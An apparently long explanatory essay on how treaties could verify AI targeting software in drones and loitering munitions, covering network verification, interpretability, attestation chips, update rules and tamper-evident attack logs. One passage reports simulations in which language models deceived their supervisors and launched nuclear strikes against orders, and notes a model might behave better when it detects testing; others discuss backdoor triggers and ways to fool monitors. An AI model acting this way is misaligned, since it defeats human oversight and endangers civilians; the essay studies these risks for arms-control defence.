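Attempting a proof of this kind can expose errors that readers and testers overlook. Suppose the checkpoint counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after about 50 days. If it resets just after an approval, the current time becomes smaller than the approval time. A program that subtracts the approval time from the current time then gets a negative number, which is below the 1,200-second limit, and leaves the warhead armed for weeks. A random test would almost never run at that moment, but the attempted proof would fail there and reveal the error. The inspector also has to measure the clock, which the proof doesn't cover. If the owner fitted one that ran at half speed, the 20 minutes would last 40.

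It would be difficult to verify a rule that the software labels something "military vehicle" only if it is one. The label is part of the network's output, but to define what counts as a correct label, engineers would need a formula that separates all pictures of military vehicles from all other pictures. If they had that formula, they would not need the network. Even people cannot always tell from a picture, since a civilian lorry may be carrying soldiers.

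Researchers therefore prove something weaker, that the label of one picture with a known label stays the same if no brightness value changes by more than a small amount. The verifying program gives each value a range instead of a single number. If a unit computes 3*x* − 2*y*, and both *x* and *y* lie between 0.49 and 0.51, its output must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The program carries such ranges through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for "tank" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the program splits the problem into cases and tries again. Each split can double the number of cases, so the program may run out of time.

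The best tools can now do this for fairly large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose networks had as few as about 100 parameters (the numbers set during training) and as many as 138 million. In the main part of the contest, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems by proving the property or finding an input that broke it. Size is therefore probably not the main obstacle to checking a network small enough to run on a cheap drone.

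The properties are much more limited. For the network with 138 million parameters, some of the problems allowed only one pixel to change. Another set tested whether a network would still recognise an indoor object if the camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone diving at 50 metres per second covers that distance in a fifth of a microsecond. The contest also included a simplified object detector, the closest match to a drone's targeting software, but it processed images only 52 pixels wide.

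Accuracy and the share of provably correct answers both fall quickly when the proof must cover larger changes. Some networks in the contest sorted tiny photographs into ten categories, and their makers had trained them to make proofs easier. One classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that its answers for 66 per cent would stay correct if each brightness value changed by at most 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified only 57 per cent correctly, and its answers were provably correct for 35 per cent. A shadow across a truck can change the brightness by more than 8 steps.

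Proofs work better when each input has a clear physical meaning. One set of 186 problems concerned 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network receives five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can write down what the advice should be. Three tools settled all the problems in this set.

### Proofs written by AI

With ordinary software, an inspector does not have to trust a proof that the owner supplies. The owner writes the proof in a language that a computer can check, and the inspector checks it with a small, well-known program. The inspector has to read the statement of the property being proved, but not the proof itself.

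Writing such proofs used to require scarce specialists, but AI has made it much easier. Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in Lean, one of these computer-checked languages. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Checking a 20-minute timer requires far simpler mathematics. The cost of proving a famous theorem is a poor guide to the cost of proofs about ordinary code, but writing the proof for a short checkpoint program should no longer be the main expense. More of the work now lies in agreeing on the property to prove and confirming that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

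AI is also making it easier to build the tools that verify neural networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude write one called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. But these tools usually report only that a property holds, without a proof that others can check. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and Vibecheck gave none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require checkable proofs, which would matter a great deal to two governments that distrust each other's software.

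### Looking inside the network

Interpretability could help show what the network is responding to when it labels something a "tank", which formal verification leaves open. Researchers record how strongly each unit reacts to many pictures and look for a pattern. One unit might react to caterpillar tracks, for example. If the units that matter most for the "tank" label reacted to snow, the inspector would have good reason to test the software on buses in snow.

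A clean result is harder to interpret, because the inspector may have missed something. To rule that out, the inspector would need a complete account of how the network works, and leading researchers have moved away from that goal. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) explained that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now favoured work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving more practical. Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to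 be a primary line of defence.

Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks mix unrelated ideas. They were persuaded by cases such as a well-known unit in an early image network that reacted both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Almost no units in that network's last layer were easy to understand, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, but it concerns image networks, the kind a drone uses, and it may well make inspections more productive.

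Knowing what each unit usually does would still not show whether the software has a backdoor. An inspector may correctly describe a unit as reacting to tank tracks and never see how it responds to one faint pattern in a trillion. The inspector would also learn exactly which features the drone uses to recognize a tank, so owners are likely to resist this method more than any other.

### Models that advise commanders

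The argument that nobody can yet verify military AI is based mainly on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the study that Help Net Security reported on in June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States point out that earlier inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons a missile gave off. AI offers no comparable signal, and interpretability research has not produced evidence that experts generally accept.

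Fujimoto and Benz, who did no experiments of their own, take their main evidence from two sets of simulations in which other researchers asked language models to play national leaders or military decision-makers. In the first, from 2024, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The second, from 2025, covered 12 newer models. Some deceived their supervisors without being told to or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that if armed forces used such models, no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced.

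That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The simulations show that a model may act against its instructions, but not how often a given military system would do so, and the models they used are now well out of date. The argument also applies less to a munition that recognises trucks. A language model might detect that it is being tested and behave better, but a small image network doesn't plan, so if it behaves differently in tests, the likely reasons are unfamiliar scenes or a planted trigger.

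Their proposals are still useful for simpler weapons. Several countries would jointly inspect the systems, under an agreement on which model weights, code, training data and logs each must share and how to protect the rest. The countries would need common definitions of the forbidden capabilities, and until they had them, people would have to keep overseeing the systems. Fujimoto and Benz also want research on safeguards against tampering and on ways to monitor the computing power that armed forces use for AI.

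For a munition, the training data may be the most useful item on that list. Inspectors cannot use the data to prove that the software is safe, but they can find out what the network was not trained on. If they found thousands of pictures of trucks in summer and none in snow, they would know to begin by testing the software on trucks in snow.

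## Confirming that the software has not been changed

A test result applies to one version of the software. If the owner then installs another version, 30,000 clean trials of the old one are weak evidence of what the munition will do. How serious this problem is depends on how often armies change the software in their weapons.

### What a freeze would cost

The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how often military software might change. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, who heads the Victory Drones project, told a forum in Kyiv on 25 September 2026 that the technology at the front can now change within several months. She was speaking about technology in general, which includes batteries and radios. Software probably changes at least as fast, because new hardware often needs new software and an army can send out a program without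 building anything.

Attacks can also supply data for the next version of the software. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia has recently sent dozens of jet-powered attack drones by day, although they are more efficient at night. Analysts think Russia uses the daytime raids to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If the analysts are right, Russia has a reason to revise the software after every large raid.

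If a treaty allowed only one new version a year and the enemy's equipment changed every three months, the software would therefore be three or four changes behind by the end of the year. Freezing the software between versions might also harm civilians, because it would block corrections. If engineers discovered in December that their network was misclassifying snow-covered buses as tanks, they would have to leave the error in place for the rest of the winter.

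The specimen clause requires much less. It forbids changes to the recognition software only between launch and impact, when few armies need to retrain a network anyway. It does not require that an inspector has tested the version running at launch. For the tests to apply to the software in use, the parties need a way to change software openly, so that an inspector can tell which version a munition is running and whether that version has passed.

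| Method | What the inspector learns | What the inspector has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison | A file matches the approved one | Whoever supplies the file or the reading | A different program running in the weapon |
| Secure start-up and attestation | Which software a chip loaded | The chip's designer and factory, and the holders of its keys | Later changes, and other processors |
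| Physical seal | Nobody has opened the case | The seal and the record of how it looked | Updates by radio |
| Emission monitoring | The processor's activity looks familiar | The sensor and the patterns it learned | New weights or thresholds |

### A matching file and a running program

The simplest method is to store a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash on the next visit. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors could hash either the whole system or only the zones open to inspection. The narrower choice is better for a munition because flight logs and mission files change on every flight, and each camera may have its own calibration settings. A hash of the whole system would therefore differ between munitions even if nobody had cheated. The hash could cover only the files that count as recognition software under the specimen clause.

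An owner might try to write a forbidden program with the same hash as a permitted one. Because the owner writes both programs, it can adjust both until their hashes match, which is easier than matching a hash that someone else chose. For a good hash function with 256-bit outputs, this still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years. Mittelsteadt's estimate of "perhaps decades" is far too low for such a function, but the accompanying warning is fair, because hash functions from reputable standards bodies have turned out to have serious flaws.

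The greater weakness is that a matching hash does not prove that the file came from this munition, that the munition runs it, or that the other munitions in the depot run it too.

If the munition's own computer supplies the hash, a forbidden program could repeat the approved value. The inspector can make this harder by choosing a new random number *n* and asking for the hash of *n* followed by the software, written H(*n* ‖ software), so that an old answer won't match. But a computer with enough memory could keep a copy of the approved software for answering inspectors and run a different program.

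An inspector who read every memory chip directly would find the second program, but the owner would object that the reading device could copy everything secret on the chips. The two sides would need a device that displays only "match" or "no match", and they would be as suspicious of each other over it as they are over equipment for authenticating warheads.

To cover a whole fleet, the inspector can check a random sample of munitions, as inspectors did with missiles under New START. If 5 per cent of a large fleet ran a different program, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the altered munitions. This works only if the owner cannot change the munitions after learning which ones the inspector has chosen, so the inspector would have to point at a munition and have someone disconnect its radio and data port at once.

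Mittelsteadt also imagines a "hashing device" inside the weapon that periodically computes the hash and broadcasts it to an observer. This would cover the time between visits, but a munition that transmits regularly reveals its position to the enemy. The device could instead store its readings until the flight is over, which is easier for a drone that returns than for a loitering munition.

Mittelsteadt's other suggestion is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot understand it. An inspector could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with later ones, without relying on a hash. This would be a large risk for the owner, because anyone holding a working copy can look for weaknesses in it. By the end of 2019, DARPA, the American military's research agency, had estimated that cracking the best existing techniques would take about a day's work.

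### A chip that reports what it has loaded

Many computers already check their software when they start. In a secure start-up, the chip first runs a small, permanent program installed at the factory, called the root of trust. It checks the digital signature on the next program and starts that program only if the signature is valid. The next program checks the one after it, and so on. These checks protect the owner against intruders but don't restrain the owner, who holds the signing key and can sign a forbidden program as easily as a permitted one.

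An inspector needs a record of what the chip started. Before each program runs, the chip hashes it and combines the result with a stored value *R*:

*R*(new) = H( *R*(old) ‖ H(program) ).

Software can add to *R* but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with *R* to produce a report called an attestation. The private key it signs with never leaves the chip. If *R* matches the value the inspector calculated for the approved programs, the chip loaded those programs the last time it started.

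The report does not cover everything that happens later. An approved program might receive new weights by radio and start using them without changing *R*. To prevent this, the program must either refuse new weights or hash them and add the result to *R*. An inspector could check that it does by reading the short piece of code that loads the network.

Attestation would require very little computing from a munition. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes a second can hash a 100-megabyte network in a fifth of a second. The munition could therefore attest at launch and again during its approach, which would allow the comparison that the specimen clause requires. Since the munition then destroys itself, the second report has to be sent by radio, which jamming may block, or survive in the wreckage.

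The result would be more useful if the warhead could not arm without it. In the design with a checkpoint, the operator's signed approval could also contain the expected value of *R*, and the checkpoint would arm the warhead only if the recognition computer attested to that value. Without this link, someone could add a cheap second computer to do the targeting while the attested one went unused.

All of this depends on who made the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how states might check each other's use of large AI systems. They think security features built into chips could give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips do, and note that some versions are already common. But they count untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem, and they list developing a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match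 the published design as an open task.

The drones in Ukraine show how hard it would be to find a chip supplier that both sides trust. Several Russian models carry a computer from Nvidia, an American company. If the manufacturer in effect vouched for each chip's key, Russia would have to worry that American officials could obtain a key and forge a report that a compliant drone was running forbidden software. If Russia switched to its own chip, the United States would have to worry that the chip would report approved software whatever it was running.

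The parties could instead design a small security chip together, using only well-known parts, and let each side choose samples to cut open. If a dishonest maker had altered a tenth of a large batch, an inspector who cut open 30 randomly chosen chips would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, chance of picking no altered ones. The inspector has to choose the samples after the maker delivers the batch and before anybody installs the rest. The method also assumes an inspector can recognise an altered chip under a microscope, which is the one unsolved task on Baker and colleagues' list.

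### Seals and stray signals

A physical seal, such as the glitter seals that the Norwegian and British teams tried, shows whether somebody has opened a case. Both sides can understand how it works, and the owner gives up no secrets. The inspector has to trust the photograph of the original pattern and assume that nobody can copy the seal or get around it.

A seal can help show that software has not been changed only if the hardware prevents anyone from changing it without breaking the seal. Otherwise, an update could arrive by radio and leave the seal intact. The owner could, for example, store the approved software in a memory chip that accepts new data only when someone moves a switch inside the sealed case. An inspector could confirm in a few minutes that the radio cannot write to that chip.

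Sealing a munition also prevents corrections to its software unless someone breaks the seal. This may be acceptable for munitions in long-term storage. One seal on a crate or launch tube could cover several munitions, and a broken seal would show that they had left the reserve. Sealing would not work for small drones that soldiers modify near the front, because they routinely open the case.

Another method uses Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic signals that electronic devices give off as they process code. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor that first learns an inspected weapon's usual signal patterns and then reports unfamiliar ones. The signals from a busy computer are too garbled to reconstruct its algorithms easily. Mittelsteadt counts this as an advantage, because the sensor can detect a change without reading the code or revealing the algorithms.

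The best evidence for this comes from DARPA-funded research, in which a similar system detected malware in small computers more than 99 per cent of the time. Mittelsteadt's conclusion that monitors could detect illicit activity "beyond a reasonable doubt" is too optimistic, because how much an alarm proves depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If a sensor caught 99 per cent of altered munitions and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unaltered ones, then in a fleet of 10,000 with ten altered munitions, it would produce about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Mittelsteadt also notes that chips give off different signals as they wear out, and that power lines can disturb the readings, as can radar jammers, which are common on front lines.

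A more basic problem is that emission monitoring is better suited to detecting new programs than changes to an existing neural network. Malware adds instructions, so it changes what the processor does. A retrained network of the same size can carry out exactly the same sequence of multiplications with different numbers, and lowering a threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 changes even less. Very precise measurements might detect some effect of the numbers themselves, but a sensor that sensitive could also expose the weights, so the owner would have good reason to refuse it.

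### Proving a result about a secret model

The methods described so far help an inspector recognise a version that has already passed its tests. The owner still has to let the inspector use the model to run those tests. Cryptography offers a way to do this without giving the inspector the weights.

The owner first publishes a commitment, *C* = H(*w* ‖ *s*), where H is a hash function, *w* stands for the weights and settings, and *s* is a long random number. The owner cannot later change the weights or settings without changing *C*. The random number prevents others from working out *w* by guessing. Without it, if *w* were only a threshold with two decimal places, anyone could find it by hashing all hundred possible values and comparing the results with *C*.

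After the owner has published *C*, the inspector reveals the test pictures. The owner runs the model and supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement:

there are *w* and *s* such that H(*w* ‖ *s*) = *C*, **and** the model with weights *w* makes at most *k* violations on these pictures.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the owner says that the product of *A* and *B* is *D*, and all three matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The inspector can instead choose a random column *v* of 1,000 numbers and check whether *A*(*Bv*) = *Dv*, which takes only three million. A wrong *D* passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, and the chance of this is at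 most 1 in *p* when each number in *v* is chosen from *p* possible values. Zero-knowledge methods apply similar checks to numbers that the owner has committed to but keeps hidden.

Preparing the proof is the slow part. How much longer it takes than running the network depends on the method and the network, but a hypothetical case shows what would be feasible on a munition. Suppose proving takes a thousand times as long as running the network, and the drone's computer processes 30 pictures a second. A proof for one picture would take that computer 33 seconds, longer than the ten seconds the drone needs to dive 500 metres. Proofs for every picture in a 20-minute flight would take about two weeks.

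The owner should therefore produce the proofs on the ground, before the munition flies. At the same speeds, a single small computer would take 17 minutes to run the software on the 30,000 test pictures and about 12 days to prove the results. The owner could shorten this with larger machines, and needs to do the work only once for each version of the software.

The proof covers only the committed weights, so a state could commit to a careful model, prove that it behaves well and load a careless one into its munitions. The inspector therefore has to check that the weights in the munitions match *C*, for instance by having the security chip hash them together with *s*. The proof also does not show how the model behaves in scenes that the test left out.

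### A computer that both sides trust

A secret test takes less computation if it runs on a computer that both sides have examined and guard together. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" of this kind. The owner would bring the model in encrypted form, and the inspector would bring the pictures. The computer would run the test, display the number of violations and erase everything. Testing the 30,000 pictures would take about 17 minutes at the drone's speed, because the computer does not have to produce a proof.

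This method requires both sides to trust the equipment in a room instead of mathematics. The inspector has to trust that the computer runs the model it receives, and the owner has to trust that it cannot leak the weights. Both can inspect the parts beforehand and keep guards at the door. Because a single room could serve many weapon types, the parties could examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine a computer inside every munition. They would still have to compare the hash of the tested model with the hashes of the models in the fleet.

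The wider scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is difficult to transfer to weapons because it covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check a declaration. One uses the chips' security features, two use external devices, and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The external devices are network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. Inspectors can use the sensor readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.

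A drone with a single $249 computer has no cluster traffic for a tap to intercept, and nobody can keep a meter on its battery during an attack. Drones are also harder to keep track of than large, fixed data centres because they are small, numerous and scattered. Even training their small models may use too little computing to fall within the scheme. Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they are considering the easier case of data centres. The methods that rely on people are the easiest to apply to drones, because engineers and soldiers know what they install.

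### Rules for updates

Since freezing the software would be too burdensome, a treaty has to specify what happens when it changes. Those rules should apply whether or not a change seems "significant", because the amount of data changed is a poor guide to the effect. Retraining a network to recognize one new kind of camouflage may alter every weight slightly, while a dangerous change to a decision threshold may alter a single number.

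The parties could sort the software by function and treat any change in a file's hash as an update. A set of rules for the specimen munition might look like this:

| What changes | Before the owner uses it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, radio or battery software | Nothing, provided it can reach the arming circuit only through the checkpoint | None |
| Higher confidence threshold, or fewer target types | Register the new hash | None beyond confirming what changed |
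| Network weights, lower threshold, or more target types | Register the new hash and pass the agreed tests | New tests for each version |
| Checkpoint, clock or security chip | Let inspectors examine the new design | Full inspection |

Stricter settings are exempt because, if the network stays the same, they cannot make the software attack anything new in a given picture. Every picture that scores above 0.95 also scores above 0.9, so raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 can only prevent attacks. Removing a type from the target list has the same effect. Without revealing the weights, the owner could prove to the inspector that nothing else had changed.

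The hash shows whether the software has been updated, so nobody has to decide that. The treaty organisation would run the tests and announce a pass or a fail, and the owner would decide when to install a version that had passed. If the two disagreed about which row of the table applied, the stricter row could apply until they resolved the dispute. However, owners would resist, with some justification, any rule that let foreigners delay a correction in wartime.

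Security chips could enforce the rule by accepting new software only if both the owner and the treaty organisation had signed it. This would let the organisation block software updates to the weapons of a state at war. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A less threatening chip would install whatever the owner signed but add the hash of each new version to a list that nobody could erase. The owner could still break the rule, but doing so would leave evidence.

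Such a chip would also make emergency patches possible. If an enemy found a way to fool the software, the owner could register the hash of a corrected version, give the treaty organisation an encrypted copy and install the correction the same night. The tests would follow within, say, 14 days, and the owner would have to withdraw the patch if it failed. Registration should be confidential at first, because the enemy would learn from a public notice that its trick had stopped working.

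Emergency patches would need a limit on their number, because an owner who issued a new one every fortnight would never have to use tested software. A limit of four a year, roughly one for each three-month change in technology, would leave the fleet on untested software for at most 56 days a year. A state that needed more patches could ask for them, but would have to accept faster tests.

Running the tests need not cause much delay. If five versions are in service and each is updated four times a year, 30,000 trials per update come to 600,000 trials a year, which would take less than six hours at 30 pictures a second. Preparing new pictures for each update, so that owners could not train the software on the old ones, would take much longer.

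### Equipment that outlasts its cryptography

A security chip may stay in a weapon or depot for many years, and its signatures must remain impossible to forge throughout that time. A joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 makes this harder to take for granted. Researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

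Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move to the newer methods faster and to deal with equipment that can't be patched, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The NSA also warned that signatures on built-in software and hardware roots of trust, which attestation depends on, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the hardware (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (NSA, 2024) had already noted that manufacturers often lock in the method for checking such signatures for a system's whole life.

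If somebody learned to break a chip's signature method, they might compute its private key from the public one. The weapon's owner could then forge attestations that it was running approved software, and a program on board might be able to forge an operator's approval. An inspector could still rely on an old report if the treaty organisation had received it before anyone could forge it, but not if the owner supplied it years later from its own files.

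The newer methods are the obvious choice for monitoring equipment, but they rely on different mathematics. ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, relies on lattice problems. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic has weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical way to break the standard but is "somewhat less confident" in it over the long run. In 2024, the NSA's preferred method for signing built-in software relied only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer than lattice problems.

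The signer of a hash-based signature must never use the same part of the key twice, so each key can provide only a limited number of signatures. A key might provide 2²⁰, or about a million, which is enough for a chip that attests once an hour, because it would use fewer than 88,000 in ten years. The danger is that a chip loses power, loses its record of which parts it has used, and uses one again. The method is safer for software updates, where a well-run office does the signing and the weapon only checks the signature. For attestations, the parties could require both a hash-based and a lattice-based signature on every report, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

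States would also have to plan for replacing the chips. Security officials want cryptography that owners can change quickly when a weakness appears, but inspectors want a root of trust that owners cannot change. Putting the chip in a socket, and letting technicians replace it only while inspectors watch, would partly satisfy both. That is practical for a few hundred monitors in depots. For loitering munitions, it would be easier to put the new chip in the next production run and let the army use up the old ones.

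## Auditing an attack afterwards

Inspectors use hashes, seals and security chips to learn what a munition will do before anyone launches it. Gubrud and Altmann considered this unworkable in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Under their scheme, a state keeps its software secret but must be able to show, after any attack, that a person ordered it. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want autonomous weapons banned. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with several additions.

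Kallenborn, who does not discuss the scheme, also wants inspectors to look at how states use drones in combat rather than how they make them. The drawback is that nobody can discover a violation until after an attack.

### What the console and the weapon record

At the operator's console, the army would store the video and other data the operator saw, the commands the console received, and a second video showing the console and the operator's hands on the controls. In Altmann's version, the recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the command to attack. It also identifies the operator and the commander responsible, who may be the same person. Gubrud and Altmann suggest giving each of them a physical key that holds an identity code. They would be personally accountable for the keys, and the weapon would not work without the keys.

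When the weapon launches a missile or fires a gun, it makes its own record of the time and the data its systems were producing. The army keeps both records in what Altmann calls black boxes. Outsiders see nothing at this stage, because live monitoring could impede operations and help the enemy.

Next to each black box is a glass box, a recorder whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine. It computes a hash of the record and stores the hash with a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier" (UFI). For a record *r* and a command issued at time *t*, it is

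UFI = ( H(*r*), *t* ).

Rival states might not trust the same hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that Russia may prefer its own standard while the United States uses SHA-256, and that the parties can run both in parallel. If the glass box stored both hashes, a forger would need an altered record that matched both, so the seal would hold as long as either function was sound.

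### Why the console's time has to come first

Immediately after the attack, the console's glass box sends its UFI by radio to the weapon's glass box, which stores it beside its own entry. The stored UFI shows that the weapon was in contact with the console at about the time of the attack.

The treaty organisation also compares the two time stamps, because a command can cause a shot only if it comes first. If a drone fired at 10:00:04 and the console recorded the command at 10:00:06, then either a clock was wrong or somebody gave the command after the drone had fired.

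A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, so two boxes whose clocks drift in opposite directions could be 3.5 seconds apart after a day, which is enough to reverse the order in this example. The boxes would have to synchronise their clocks before each flight. If each clock could still be wrong by up to *e* seconds, the order would be certain only when the time stamps differed by more than 2*e*. Clock error matters for a remotely fired gun, where the shot follows the command within a fraction of a second, but it hardly matters for the specimen munition, which may strike many minutes after the approval.

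The comparison does not work at all for automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because they fire without a command. Gubrud and Altmann would permit such guns under human supervision and still have their actions recorded. Altmann lists the inclusion of these guns among the questions that need more research.

### One attack under the specimen clause

A loitering munition destroys its own records when it strikes, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack. The station would store the data and compute both hashes. An attack under the specimen clause might go as follows, with invented times.

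| Time | Event | What the army stores | What the glass box stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Launch | Munition's serial number, hash of its recognition software | Hash of this record, time |
| 14:09:52 | The operator approves a truck | Picture and position of the truck, video of the console and the operator's hands, identity codes | First UFI |
| 14:09:53 | The munition receives the approval and the first UFI | The munition's confirmation | Hash of the confirmation, time |
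| 14:21:15 | The munition begins its dive, 500 metres from the target | Last picture and position, hash of its recognition software | Second UFI |
| 14:21:25 | The signal stops | Time of the last signal | Hash of this record, time |

Three weeks later, the treaty organisation collects the UFIs. Seven months after that, it selects this attack and asks the army for the original records. It hashes the records and the results match the stored codes, so it can trust that nobody has altered the records since that afternoon.

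The examiners now go through the clause. The munition struck 11 minutes and 33 seconds after approval, within the 20 minutes allowed. Its last reported position was 2.3 kilometres from where the truck had been at approval. Even if it then flew its last 500 metres directly away from that point, it struck at most 2.8 kilometres away, well within the 5-kilometre limit. The hash of the recognition software was the same at launch and at the start of the dive. A named operator's key was in the console, and the video shows a hand pressing the button.

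The identity of the target is less certain. Both pictures show a truck with a torn green cover, which is good evidence that the munition was still following the right truck. But the last picture was taken ten seconds before impact, and the record does not show what the munition hit.

### Collecting the hashes and opening the records

In the 2013 version, inspectors download the UFIs during periodic visits and check that the glass boxes work and are properly installed. Altmann adds a quicker method, in which the consoles send their UFIs to a national server and the organisation downloads them over a secure channel.

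Speed matters because the hash fully protects the record only once it is out of the owner's control. Until then, an owner who broke into the glass box could replace both the video and its hash. The box can make this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that removing or changing one entry invalidates all the later ones. This method requires no new invention. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on keeping evidence of automated decisions, notes that engineers were building tamper-evident logs before current AI systems existed.

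If an enemy stole the organisation's database, the time stamps next to the hashes would show how many attacks an army had made and when. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find "only strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. The glass box could hide the times by hashing them along with the record, but the organisation could not then check that the command came first until it received the originals.

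When the organisation asks for an original, Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. A single hash does not allow this, because the organisation needs the whole record to recompute it. The glass box should therefore hash the record in pieces. Suppose the pieces are the picture, the video of the operator's hands, the commands and the identity codes, with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The box stores only

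H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ).

To reveal only the commands, the state hands them over with *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The organisation computes *h*₃ from the commands and can then check the stored value. This structure, called a Merkle tree, is already standard in the public logs of website certificates. Short pieces such as the identity codes need a random number added before hashing, so that nobody can guess them.

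### How many records to open

The organisation cannot examine every attack in a large war, but it does not have to, because the arithmetic is the same as for test flights.

If 2 per cent of the recorded attacks broke the rule, 150 randomly chosen records would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 150 would work almost equally well for 10,000 attacks or 200,000. If each record took an hour to examine, one person could finish the audit in about a month.

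A lower rate of violations is much harder to detect. If one attack in a thousand is forbidden, checking 150 records would expose a violation only 14 per cent of the time, and the organisation would have to check almost 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The examiners also have to recognise a violation when they see one. If they notice only half of them, a true rate of 2 per cent is as hard to detect as a rate of 1 per cent would be if they noticed them all, and they need about 300 records instead of 150.

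The organisation should draw the sample only after it has received the hashes, so that the owner cannot predict the selection. The 2013 paper let the organisation request records only when evidence supported a suspicion. Altmann keeps these challenges but adds random selection, which does not require governments to accuse anyone.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

The calculation covers only recorded attacks. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, of which 200 break the rule, and leaves 180 of those 200 out of its records. The records then contain 20 violations among 9,820 attacks, and the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one violation falls from 95 to 26 per cent. If the army leaves out all 200, the organisation could check every record and find no violations.

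A cheating owner will leave out the attacks that matter. Police body cameras raise a similar problem. *Automated policing*, an article on body-worn video, questions whether the cameras have made policing more accountable when officers have discretion to turn them on and off.

Attacks in which AI selects the targets have already happened. Altmann wrote in April 2024 that weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from early models that forces may have used in Libya and Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. No operator approved the attack on any particular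 soldier, so there would have been no such approval to record.

A treaty could make a missing record itself a violation, so the organisation would not have to prove that the drone had acted alone. Somebody would still have to discover the attack, perhaps from outside signs such as a reaction too fast for a human operator.

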